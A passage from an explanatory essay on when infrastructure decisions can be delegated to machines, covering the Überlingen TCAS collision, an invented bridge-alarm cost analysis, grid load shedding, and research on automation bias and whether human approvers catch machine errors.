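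| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. By then the aircraft was descending, so obeying TCAS would have meant reversing a manoeuvre the crew had just begun.

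The BFU found that the controller's instruction, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below. The aircraft would almost certainly also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. Either the controller or TCAS alone would have been good enough, and the danger came from having both under precedence rules that the BFU describes as incomplete and partly contradictory.

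The accident only partly supports the speed premise. The decision came too fast for a person because several slower protections had already failed. In the last half-minute, the controller was too slow. His radar screen could not show him the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision, and the BFU thought it unlikely that he could then have found a safe instruction in time. Two minutes earlier, however, a person could have solved the problem easily. Maintenance on the radar system that night had disabled a visual conflict warning, which would have given the controller about two and a half minutes. He was also working alone at two screens, with a faulty telephone system, while his colleague rested.

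TCAS was meant to do that job. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU as calling it a "last line of defence". The machine takes over for less than a minute when other protections have failed, which is a far narrower delegation than letting software run a grid all day.

### When pilots must follow the machine

Since 1997, ICAO had advised pilots in its training guidance to follow a resolution advisory over a conflicting instruction from a controller, but national and company rules varied. In January 2001, two wide-bodied aircraft with the equipment nearly collided over Japan, injuring people on board. ICAO wrote to its members in August 2002, two months after Überlingen, asking them to correct their rules and train their crews.

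The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British text of a standard European rule, now requires pilots to follow an advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The crew then return to their earlier instructions, and the controller takes charge again.

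The machine effectively makes the decision, and the pilot carries it out unless the exception applies. An advisory is still formally a recommendation, because nothing happens until a pilot moves the controls. The arrangement would rank around level 4 or 5 on the ten-level scale, which badly understates how much the rule delegates.

One reason to favour the machine is that a controller may not know about the advisory. Another is that the equipment on the two aircraft coordinates. According to ICAO's training material, a crew who ignore an advisory also limit the choices open to the other aircraft's equipment, which leaves that aircraft less protected than if the first had carried no equipment at all. An override that seems reasonable in one cockpit can therefore defeat a plan that depends on both. The same problem could arise wherever machines at different sites coordinate, for example if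 two grid companies let software balance the flow between them.

#### How often pilots comply

A clear rule does not guarantee that people follow it. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used 12 months of radar records from the busiest part of European airspace. They examined 1,176 initial advisories that each lasted at least eight seconds, and judged the pilots' responses in two ways.

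| Method | Correct after 8 seconds | Correct after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A: compares the aircraft's rate of climb or descent with the required rate | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| B: also allows for reaction time and the aircraft's earlier movement | 55.0%, plus 31.4% weak responses | 53.7%, plus 28.4% weak responses |

Method B allows the pilot five seconds to react, then assumes an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS orders a climb. Eight seconds later, the pilot has had three seconds to change the vertical speed and could have reached −1,500 + 3 × 483, or about −50 feet per minute. The method subtracts another 300 to allow for imprecise data, which sets the limit at about −350. A pilot still descending at 300 feet per minute would therefore count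 as complying, whereas the stricter method would require a climb by then.

Compliance was lowest for orders to climb or descend, at no more than 33% by either method. Under Method B, about 40% of the pilots who received these orders moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and only around 5% moved in the opposite direction. Poor execution seems to account for most of the shortfall, and disobedience for much less.

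Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the pilots' reasons, but a survey of 3,800 pilots, reported in EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, gives some idea of them. Pilots did not follow 15% of advisories, and the main reason, in 45% of those cases, was that they had seen the other aircraft. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns crews not to disregard an advisory because of what they see. At night, a pilot may be watching the wrong aircraft or misjudging its height. Overriding an advisory may feel justified, and sometimes it may work, but the rule forbids it because pilots cannot reliably tell when it will.

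If the problem is mostly execution, a machine can take that over. Airbus offers an autopilot function that flies the avoidance manoeuvre itself, and the crew can return to manual flying at any moment. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that A350 and A380 crews left the autopilot on in 91% of these events. This is the manufacturer's own figure, and it measures how willing crews were to use the function, not how much safer it made them. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, has studied extending automatic responses to other manufacturers' aircraft, also to address the execution problem. The evidence for a benefit is mixed, however. In Smith's simulator study, the level of automation made no measurable difference to performance.

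Collision avoidance is easier to delegate than most infrastructure decisions. The machine has one narrow goal and only a few orders it can give, and within a minute everyone knows whether the manoeuvre worked. After a bridge alarm, there may be hours to decide, and the right answer may never become clear.

### The bridge alarm in figures

Return to the invented bridge at ten to three in the morning. To compare the possible policies, suppose that the following figures are correct:

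- If the bridge stays open, the chance that it fails on a given day is 1 in 10,000.
- The alarm sounds on 95% of the days when the bridge would fail, and on 1% of the days when it would not.
- A full day's closure costs £200,000, including delays and longer journeys for ambulances.
- A collapse costs £100 million, including a sum for the people killed.

A chance of 1 in 10,000 a day is about 3.6% a year, so this bridge is in very poor condition. Few owners would leave such a bridge open without restrictions if they knew the figure, but owners rarely know it.

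The probability of failure after an alarm follows from Bayes' rule:

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094, or 0.94%.

About 99 alarms in 100 are therefore false. The alarm sounds three or four times a year, and a true one comes about once in 29 years. An officer who hears that the alarm "catches 95% of failures" might easily think a collapse is likely, while one who has sat through ten false alarms might think it impossible, and both would be badly wrong.

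Closing the bridge for the day costs £200,000, while leaving it open has an expected cost of £100 million times the probability of collapse. Closing is cheaper whenever that probability is above 0.2%. After an alarm, the probability is more than four times this threshold, so the owner should close the bridge even though the alarm is almost certainly false. If it does prove false, closing was still the right decision.

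#### Four policies compared

The on-call engineer can review each alarm in two hours, including the drive. Suppose the engineer dismisses 10% of true alarms and 80% of false ones. If the engineer doesn't dismiss an alarm, the bridge is closed for the rest of the day. Suppose also that failure is equally likely at any hour, and that closing the bridge prevents the whole loss. The average cost per alarm, rounded, is then as follows.

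| Policy | Expected loss from collapse | Cost of closure | Total per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | £941,000 | £0 | £941,000 |
| Review it with traffic running | £165,000 | £38,000 | £203,000 |
| Close automatically for the whole day | £0 | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Close automatically, and let the engineer reopen | £86,000 | £55,000 | £141,000 |

The second and fourth policies use the same engineer, who makes the same mistakes. They differ only in whether the road stays open during the two-hour review. Keeping it open carries a twelfth of the day's risk, worth about £78,400, while closing it costs about £16,700. This accounts for the £62,000 difference between the two policies.

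The remaining costs of the fourth policy come from the engineer's errors. A wrongly dismissed alarm exposes traffic to the other 22 hours of risk, which costs an average of £86,000 per alarm. False alarms that the engineer fails to dismiss add about £36,000 in unnecessary closures.

#### How good the engineer has to be

Letting an engineer override the machine is worthwhile only if the engineer judges alarms fairly well. If the engineer wrongly dismissed more than about 17% of true alarms, closing for the whole day would be cheaper than allowing the engineer to reopen. An engineer who decided by tossing a coin would bring the cost to about £540,000 per alarm.

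The owner cannot learn from experience whether the engineer's rate is 10% or 20%, because a true alarm comes once every 29 years and an engineer might see only one in a career. The best evidence would come from exercises in which the engineer reviews recordings from damaged bridges, mixed with enough false alarms to make dismissing alarms routine. That evidence would still be imperfect, because the engineer would know it was an exercise.

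#### Whether the machine has to do the closing

On this calculation, it is better to close first and check afterwards, but a machine need not do the closing. A duty officer who lowered the barriers as soon as the alarm sounded would achieve the same £141,000. Each minute of delay adds about £650 in risk and saves about £140 in closure costs, so a ten-minute delay has a net cost of roughly £5,000 per alarm, which is modest beside the £62,000 at stake in the choice of policy.

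The stronger reason for automatic closure is that the officer may not close the bridge at all. After several false alarms, it would be natural for the officer to wait for the engineer, which turns the fourth policy into the second. Automation would add little if the officer reliably closed the bridge after every alarm. But an officer who must always close it has no decision to make, so the owner has already delegated that decision to the alarm.

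#### When the answer changes

These conclusions depend on the figures, especially the daily risk of failure. If that risk were below about 1 in 47,000, the probability of failure after an alarm would be under 0.2%, and closing for the day would cost more than it saved. On a sound bridge with a daily risk of one in a million, an alarm with this many false positives would raise the risk only to about 1 in 10,500, which is almost no reason to close.

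Closing for the day would also stop being worthwhile if the alarm sounded on more than about 4.7% of safe days. The estimated cost of a collapse has more room for error, since closing is worthwhile if that cost is above about £21 million. But an owner who counted only the price of a small replacement bridge, and left out the deaths, could arrive at an estimate below that figure.

Assuming that failure is equally likely at any hour probably makes waiting look better than it is. If wires are snapping now, the next two hours may be the most dangerous. Suppose half of the day's risk falls in those two hours and closing the road avoids that half. Reviewing the alarm with traffic running would then cost about £555,000, compared with £102,000 for closing the road first and letting the engineer reopen it.

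The figures support the earlier suggestion of treating closing and reopening differently, in this case by assigning them to different decision-makers. The machine may close the road by itself, because the loss from a needless closure is limited and people can end it. Reopening exposes traffic to the large loss, so it should wait for a person with better information. Similarly, in aviation the machine orders the aircraft away from danger, and people decide when to resume the original route. An owner who asks only whether the machine or the human should control the bridge could miss the option of dividing the decisions between them.

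### Research on closing monitored bridges

*Supporting Rational Decision-Making in Civil Engineering* (Verzobio, 2020), a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, separates two steps that people often treat as one. The first is to judge the state of the structure from the sensor data, and the second is to choose an action given that judgement. In the invented case, the 0.94% comes from the first step and the 0.2% threshold belongs to the second. An engineer may be the right person to estimate the probability of failure but have no special authority on how many hours of delay a life is worth.

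Verzobio argues that Bayesian inference and expected utility theory, the methods used in the calculation above, are the only consistent way to take the two steps under uncertainty. People often reason differently, and Verzobio identifies the representativeness heuristic as a particular danger in monitoring. Someone using it judges how likely a cause is by how closely the evidence resembles it. A rising strain reading fits a failing bridge, so the person concludes that the bridge is failing and neglects how rarely bridges fail. This supports letting software do the arithmetic, at least for the first step.

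When a bridge's manager is not its owner, the two can both be rational and still choose differently because one tolerates more risk. Verzobio shows that monitoring information can then have a negative value, meaning that one of them would prefer not to have it.

Suppose the invented bridge's daily risk is only 1 in 100,000, so that an alarm implies an expected loss of about £95,000. The owner would rather accept that risk than pay £200,000 to close the bridge, but the manager is more cautious and closes it at every alarm. By the owner's reckoning, each closure wastes about £105,000, and the owner would be better off without sensors.

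Software could remove the disagreement by applying the owner's threshold every time. That would be an improvement only if the owner's threshold is better than the manager's. The owner pays for closures, while drivers bear much of the risk of a collapse, so the manager's caution may correct a bias in the owner's figures. In that case, delegating the decision to software would make the bias harder to correct.

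The larger gap between the calculation and practice is in the inputs. Laflamme and colleagues describe AI for monitoring civil structures as still generally at the research and experimental stage, with little concrete evidence that it gives owners information they can act on. An owner therefore has no good source for a figure like the 95% in the example, and the ten wire-cutting tests suggested earlier would be too few to confirm it. Laflamme and colleagues suggest generating examples of damage with digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a structure. These could help, but a twin will include only the kinds of damage its makers know how to simulate.

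They also want people to stay involved and combine the software's output with inspection reports, field experience and knowledge of which repairs are feasible. The engineer who decides whether to reopen the bridge could do this, and an automatic closure gives that engineer two hours to do it with no traffic on the deck.

An owner can sometimes decide even when the inputs are uncertain. With the other figures unchanged, closing the road for a day after an alarm is still cheaper than ignoring it, even if the alarm catches only 25% of failures. The owner can measure the false alarm rate within a year or two. The daily risk of failure is harder to measure, and an owner who cannot say whether it is closer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 does not yet know whether the alarm should close the road for a day.

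### When no action is safe

The cautious option for the bridge has drawbacks, but some decisions have no cautious option at all. Suppose a power line fails on a winter evening, and the remaining lines into a region are overloaded. Software estimates a 5% chance that they will fail one after another and black out two million customers for ten hours. Cutting off one district of 40,000 customers for two hours would prevent this.

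The cut would lose 80,000 customer-hours of supply, and the blackout 20 million. By this measure, cutting is better whenever the chance of a blackout is above 0.4%, and here it is 5%. But 19 times out of 20 the district would lose its supply unnecessarily, and someone there may depend on a home ventilator with an hour of battery life. An engineer can reconnect the district after ten minutes, but doing so too early might bring back the overload, and reconnection cannot undo a death. Acting first and letting a person reverse the action is therefore much less reassuring here than on the bridge.

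Counting customer-hours also ignores which customers lose supply. An optimiser that minimises the total loss may cut off the same district every time, perhaps a poor one with few businesses. Operators could defend each cut on its own, but the pattern would still be unfair. Engineers could add a penalty for repeated cuts, but its size is not a technical question, and somebody has to decide it.

The time available should determine how much of the decision people make during the emergency. If the lines will fail within seconds, nobody has time to approve cutting power to customers, so people can only choose whether to set the rules beforehand. Great Britain's grid already works this way. In August 2019, its relays disconnected customers automatically, following rules set in advance.

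If the forecast gives two hours' notice, people can do much more. They can ask factories to reduce their demand, warn the district, send a generator to someone who depends on medical equipment, or spread shorter cuts across several districts. Software can still work out which combinations would relieve the lines. Letting it choose would save little useful time and would take the decision away from people who can find out who lives in the district.

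## Whether a human who must approve catches the machine's errors

An approval rule protects people from a machine's errors only if the approver recognises a bad proposal and refuses it. For example, under the cheapest of the four bridge policies, the machine closes the road and an engineer decides when to reopen it. At twenty past three, half an hour after the closure, the software reports that the strain has returned to normal and proposes reopening. But a strain gauge has come loose from the concrete and no longer registers the load. The engineer, still at home, can approve the proposal on a laptop.

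### What a real check needs

The drive and the inspection take two hours. If the road authority expects an answer in fifteen minutes, the engineer will have to rely on the laptop alone.

The laptop shows the software's estimate and the strain graph it is based on. Both depend on the loose gauge, so studying them longer may not reveal the error. The engineer needs information from another source, such as a second gauge on its own cable or a look at the deck.

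The engineer also has to know what the evidence means. A strain reading that doesn't change as the night gets colder is suspicious, because concrete shrinks as it cools. An engineer who normally designs new bridges may never have learned to look for that.

The engineer also needs the power to refuse. If a manager can reopen the road over the engineer's objection, or the software repeats its request every five minutes until somebody approves it, the engineer can only delay the reopening.

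The engineer must also not be penalised for refusing to approve. By the earlier figures, each hour of closure costs about £8,300 and about 99 alarms in 100 are false. An engineer who insists on an inspection will therefore nearly always have kept a sound bridge closed. If managers question only the refusals, the engineer will learn to approve.

Time, information and competence determine whether the engineer notices an error, and the other two conditions determine whether the engineer then refuses the proposal. An engineer who notices 90% of bad proposals but refuses only 60% of the ones noticed will stop 54% of all bad proposals. Even if better displays helped the engineer notice every bad proposal, the same refusal rate would stop only 60%.

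### How review time shrinks as volume grows

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded power line will disconnect automatically in 20 minutes, and rerouting the power takes eight minutes. The operator must decide within 12 minutes. If the software takes two minutes to produce a proposal, the operator has ten left to check it and do any other work.

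People who must approve many decisions have less time to check each one. DB InfraGO, which manages Germany's main railway network, has an assistant called ADA-PMB that generates recommendations for train dispatchers every minute. Dispatchers still make the final decision and carry out the safety check, according to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*. Zieger and Richta (2025), who work for the company, write that the assistant should help particularly in stressful situations with many conflicts between trains. Dispatchers probably need advice most in those situations, when they have the least time to check it.

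The table uses invented figures to show the effect. A dispatcher can spend 20 minutes of each hour on reviews. A proper check takes two minutes and catches 80% of bad recommendations. The dispatcher checks as many randomly chosen recommendations as time allows and approves the rest unread.

| Recommendations per hour | Time available for each | Share properly checked | Bad recommendations caught |
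|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 minutes | All | 80% |
| 10 | 2 minutes | All | 80% |
| 60 | 20 seconds | 1 in 6 | 13% |
| 300 | 4 seconds | 1 in 30 | 3% |

The rate in the last row is close to the rate of balancing actions across NESO's whole control room. To check all 300 properly, an owner would need ten people doing nothing else.

A less demanding approach is to check only selected recommendations. If ten of the 300 include half of the errors, a dispatcher who checks those ten will catch 40% of all errors instead of 3%. This depends on picking the right ten, and software that selects the recommendations with the lowest confidence scores will miss errors with high scores. A fixed rule, such as checking every action that people cannot quickly reverse, avoids that problem but does not identify which recommendations are likely to be wrong.

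### Bainbridge's argument

An approver with enough time may still lack the ability to check the machine's decision. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation itself can cause this. She was a psychologist at University College London and wrote mainly about industrial process plants.

She begins with designers who regard operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to include the hardest cases. They must also watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

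Taking over from the machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions. One who is out of practice may make it swing above and below the target, and then cannot easily tell whether a fault or their own correction caused the swings. Because a person usually takes over after something has gone wrong, the job requires more skill than usual, even though the operator's skills have faded.

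Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer woken by a phone call has not had that preparation.

Watching for failures is also difficult. Bainbridge, citing earlier vigilance experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

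The last part of the argument applies directly to approval. An owner installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then asks a person to judge whether its decisions are right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The person cannot repeat the calculation in time, and the owner has already concluded that the computer's judgement is usually better when the two disagree.

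She based the argument on other people's studies and her knowledge of industry, not on an experiment of her own. "Impossible" is also too strong for some decisions, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A planner at MTR could confirm that a schedule keeps a crew 600 metres from live equipment without being able to produce the schedule. The bridge engineer can see that the gauge is loose by looking at it. Checking is closest to impossible when the person has only the machine's data and must decide whether the machine weighed that data correctly.

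Staff may also resist losing their skills. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

### Automation bias, complacency and loss of skill

Complacency means monitoring a system too little because it has worked well so far. Automation bias means following the machine despite having other evidence, and it can affect someone who is paying attention. Loss of skill means that a person who looks at the evidence can no longer interpret it.

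All three could lead to the same wrong approval on the bridge. A complacent engineer approves the reopening without opening the strain graph. A biased engineer sees the deck sagging in a camera image but trusts the software's report that the bridge is safe. An engineer who has lost the skill studies the flat line on the graph and sees nothing odd about it.

An owner investigating the approval needs to know which of these happened, because practice in reading graphs will not help an engineer who never opens them. Alberdi (2009) warns that the term "over-reliance" can hide such differences, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, do not address all the causes.

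Researchers also distinguish two kinds of error. An *omission error* happens when a machine fails to report a problem and the person misses it too. A *commission error* happens when the machine gives a wrong instruction or warning and the person follows it, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Approval rules can prevent only commission errors. If the software never detects that wires are snapping, it proposes nothing, and nobody gets a request to approve. To guard against faults the software misses, an owner needs another safeguard, such as the inspections of unflagged equipment discussed earlier.

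### The first experiments

Psychologists established this distinction in the 1990s with simulated flying tasks. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each spent a little over an hour at a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do.

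The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that it could fail, and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
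| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They still did better overall, with five more correct button presses in a hundred, because the aid was usually right. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how much harm the errors do. The overall gain justifies using it if all events matter equally, but not if one of the missed events is a fire.

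Skitka also found that students who felt they could leave responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some were told to check every instruction. None of these made a significant difference. Explaining automation bias to the students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but had no effect on the number of events they missed.

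The result for pairs is discouraging for owners who hope a second signature will make approval safer. But the second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so a colleague with no other work might catch more errors.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports an experiment in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine on a false warning, contrary to the rule they themselves had given for such cases. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect from making pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers looked for this correlation afterwards, and it may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming evidence that had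 not been there, so an engineer's later account of an approval may also be unreliable.

### When people and AI do better together

Those experiments used simple cockpit aids. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 newer experiments in many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed.

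They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A negative figure means the combination did worse.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
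| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In more than 95% of these systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, which resembles the recommendation and approval settings on the bridge. On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone.

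In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying photographs of birds. On the reviews, people working alone were right 55% of the time and people working with the AI 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

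Owners usually want to delegate a decision because the machine makes it better than people do. On this evidence, a human check tends to lower performance on those decisions, which is a problem for rules that require human approval.

A reviewer can lower average accuracy and still be worth having, because some errors cost far more than others. Suppose a reviewer of 1,000 proposals wrongly rejects four good ones and stops one bad one. Accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points, but if each wrong rejection costs £200,000 and the bad proposal would have cost £100 million, the review saves a net £99.2 million. The machine may also be better in ordinary conditions and people better in unusual ones, in which case the owner could require approval only for the unusual cases.

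The results varied greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of the variation. They think the results might have been better if experimenters had given the AI only the parts of a task where it was clearly stronger. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance like this, and their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to show whether the approach helps.

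### Experts doing their own work

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) give the best reason to doubt that automation bias is so strong among professionals. They asked why nine studies had found the bias and four had not. Five of the studies that found it recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. Two gave experts work unlike their own. Three gave experts a task similar to their actual work, and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found little or no bias also matched experts to suitable tasks.

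The pattern is plausible, but it rests on few studies, and even the counts are approximate because the groups add up to ten, not nine. The studies also differed in other ways, and many that found bias had asked people to predict an uncertain future, which is harder than judging something they can verify now.

Radiologists often failed to catch wrong suggestions in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

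These were professionals doing a familiar task, and experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Real products may be wrong less often than this one, and a reader in a hospital can consult earlier scans or a colleague. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the type of participant made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Expertise probably helps, but an owner should not assume it is enough.

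#### What transfers to a control room

The error rates measured in students and online workers do not transfer to grid operators. Students have little training and nothing at stake, and they usually have nobody to phone. A grid operator knows the network, can consult colleagues, and expects to answer for the decision, as the operators Koster observed did. These differences suggest that laboratory studies overstate how often operators miss the machine's errors.

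The experiments could also understate the problem. The aid in the first flying experiment failed 12 times in little more than an hour, which gave students frequent reminders to check it. Control-room software may go for months without an obvious failure, and Bainbridge's argument implies that its operators would then watch it less closely. Students are also fresh and know that somebody is studying them, while a duty officer may be seven hours into a night shift.

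The direction of the effect seems safer to apply to infrastructure operators than its size. Students, pilots and radiologists all became worse at spotting errors when a machine made them. Employers of dispatchers and grid engineers will have to measure how often their own staff miss such errors.

### Evidence from control rooms

Recent research with professional operators addresses the question less directly. Air traffic controllers have had little machine advice to check. Current tools point out possible conflicts between aircraft but do not suggest how to resolve them, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026).

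In their own experiment, professionals assessed the machine instead of approving its actions. Instructors at NATS, the British air traffic company, watched software direct simulated traffic in three half-hour runs and graded it much as they grade trainees, on a four-point scale for skills such as safety and planning. In a separate test of the grading, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 scenarios, which included runs by human trainees.

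The instructors had time, expertise and no traffic to keep moving, so their grades are probably better evidence of the software's quality than a record of hurried approvals would be. However, these tests do not measure whether a controller would stop a bad instruction in time.

NATS also teaches trainees to try to leave aircraft on paths that will stay safely apart even if nobody gives another instruction. If software had to meet the same standard, a controller could take an extra minute to review its next proposal with less risk.

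*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) found that controllers continually assess how far they can trust their colleagues, institutions and tools, which suggests that they do not passively accept whatever a screen displays. The paper recommends protecting controllers' expertise and training them in the strengths and limits of any AI they work with.

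Some railway research uses members of the public. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) recruited 33 people for one experiment through a university's participant pool. Its findings may be a good guide to how passengers would judge an AI's mistakes, but a weaker guide to how drivers or dispatchers would.

AI4REALNET, a European Union research project, aims to develop AI for power grids, railways and air traffic under three arrangements: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full AI control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the official summary of the project's work to September 2025, describes 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and methods for assessing operators' workload and trust. Its results are about software, such as a learning method that outperformed others, and it reports no trial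 of whether operators catch the AI's errors. Mussi and colleagues, who worked with companies in all three fields, call it an open question how far human oversight is feasible.

### Remedies

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some of the better evidence supports asking the engineer for a judgement before showing the machine's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied more on AI when they saw its recommendation first. People who formed their own view and then used the AI to test it relied on it more appropriately and made more accurate decisions.

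Having people answer before they see the machine's advice does not remove their bias toward accepting it. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes an experiment in which participants read X-rays, gave an answer, then saw the AI's feedback and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, evidently because some participants changed correct answers to wrong ones.

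An owner can also use the method to count such changes of mind, as suggested earlier for grid engineers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applies it to people from the US Military Academy and the general public. Participants classify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail, then see advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst. A railway could run the same kind of test with recorded traffic conflicts.

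#### Showing uncertainty and reasons

The evidence for displaying the machine's confidence, which designers often propose, is weak. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a study of people managing uncrewed vehicles with automated advice, found that confidence information did not help people use the advice more accurately or decide faster. Showing more of the basis for the advice did improve accuracy. Some earlier experiments found that graded alarms helped people who were busy with a second task, so confidence figures may still be useful in a busy control room.

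Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from confidence figures or explanations in their much larger set of experiments. These findings are compatible if explanations help only when people can check them against something. On the bridge, "94% confident" would not help the engineer, because the software calculated that figure from the loose gauge. Showing each gauge's reading beside its neighbours' would let the engineer see that one reading had stopped changing.

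Well-written explanations could even make people less likely to catch errors. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that when a language model's text is fluent, people try less hard to think of alternatives and accept more without question. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this concern plausible, but the studies it reviewed had not tested it directly.

#### Offering several options

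GridOptions already gives TenneT's operators several plans, an arrangement that Leyli-abadi and colleagues class as full human control with AI assistance. An engineer who must choose between three plans has to at least compare them, but could approve a single plan without thinking. If all three plans rest on the same faulty forecast, however, comparing them will not reveal the fault. Whether operators catch more errors when they choose from several plans still needs testing.

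Owners can also reverse the roles. Mussi and colleagues describe a railway arrangement in which the dispatcher proposes a solution and the AI checks it. The dispatcher keeps practising the hard part of the job, and the machine does the sustained checking that Bainbridge thought people could not do. This arrangement would be too slow for decisions that come every few seconds.

#### Planting errors

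An owner can test reviewers by planting false proposals among the real ones and blocking the false ones from taking effect. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If an engineer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 46% to 88%. The test may also overstate the rate, because people look harder for errors when they see more of them, and because the planted errors will be of kinds that somebody has already thought of.

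Bainbridge opposed artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Her objection applies most strongly to frequent false failures during live work. An owner could limit the loss of trust by telling staff about the tests in advance, revealing each planted error as soon as the person responds, and running most of the tests in a simulator.

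#### Practising without the machine

Unlike the other remedies, practice can restore a lost skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was not possible. She wrote that a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people need an accurate one to learn fast reactions. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so the training should cover general ways of diagnosing problems as well as responses to particular faults.

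Keeping operators practised at manual control costs money. If software cuts a cooling plant's energy use by 10%, running the plant by hand for one hour in every eight would give up about an eighth of that saving. Many owners could accept that loss. Practising by hand on a live power grid is riskier, so grid companies would have to pay for simulators and for staff to cover the shifts of colleagues in training. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. New staff will need the most practice, since they never ran the system by hand before the software was installed.

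## Who is responsible when the machine advised or decided

Suppose the engineer at home approves the proposal to reopen the bridge, and half an hour later part of the deck drops and injures a lorry driver. Asking who is responsible can mean who caused the harm, who is morally to blame, who has to explain what they did, or who has to pay. A motorist who hits a parked car while looking at a phone is responsible in all four senses, but in the bridge accident different people can be responsible in different senses.

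| Sense of "responsible" | What it requires | Example on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | An act or omission that contributed to it | The technician whose glue let the strain gauge come loose |
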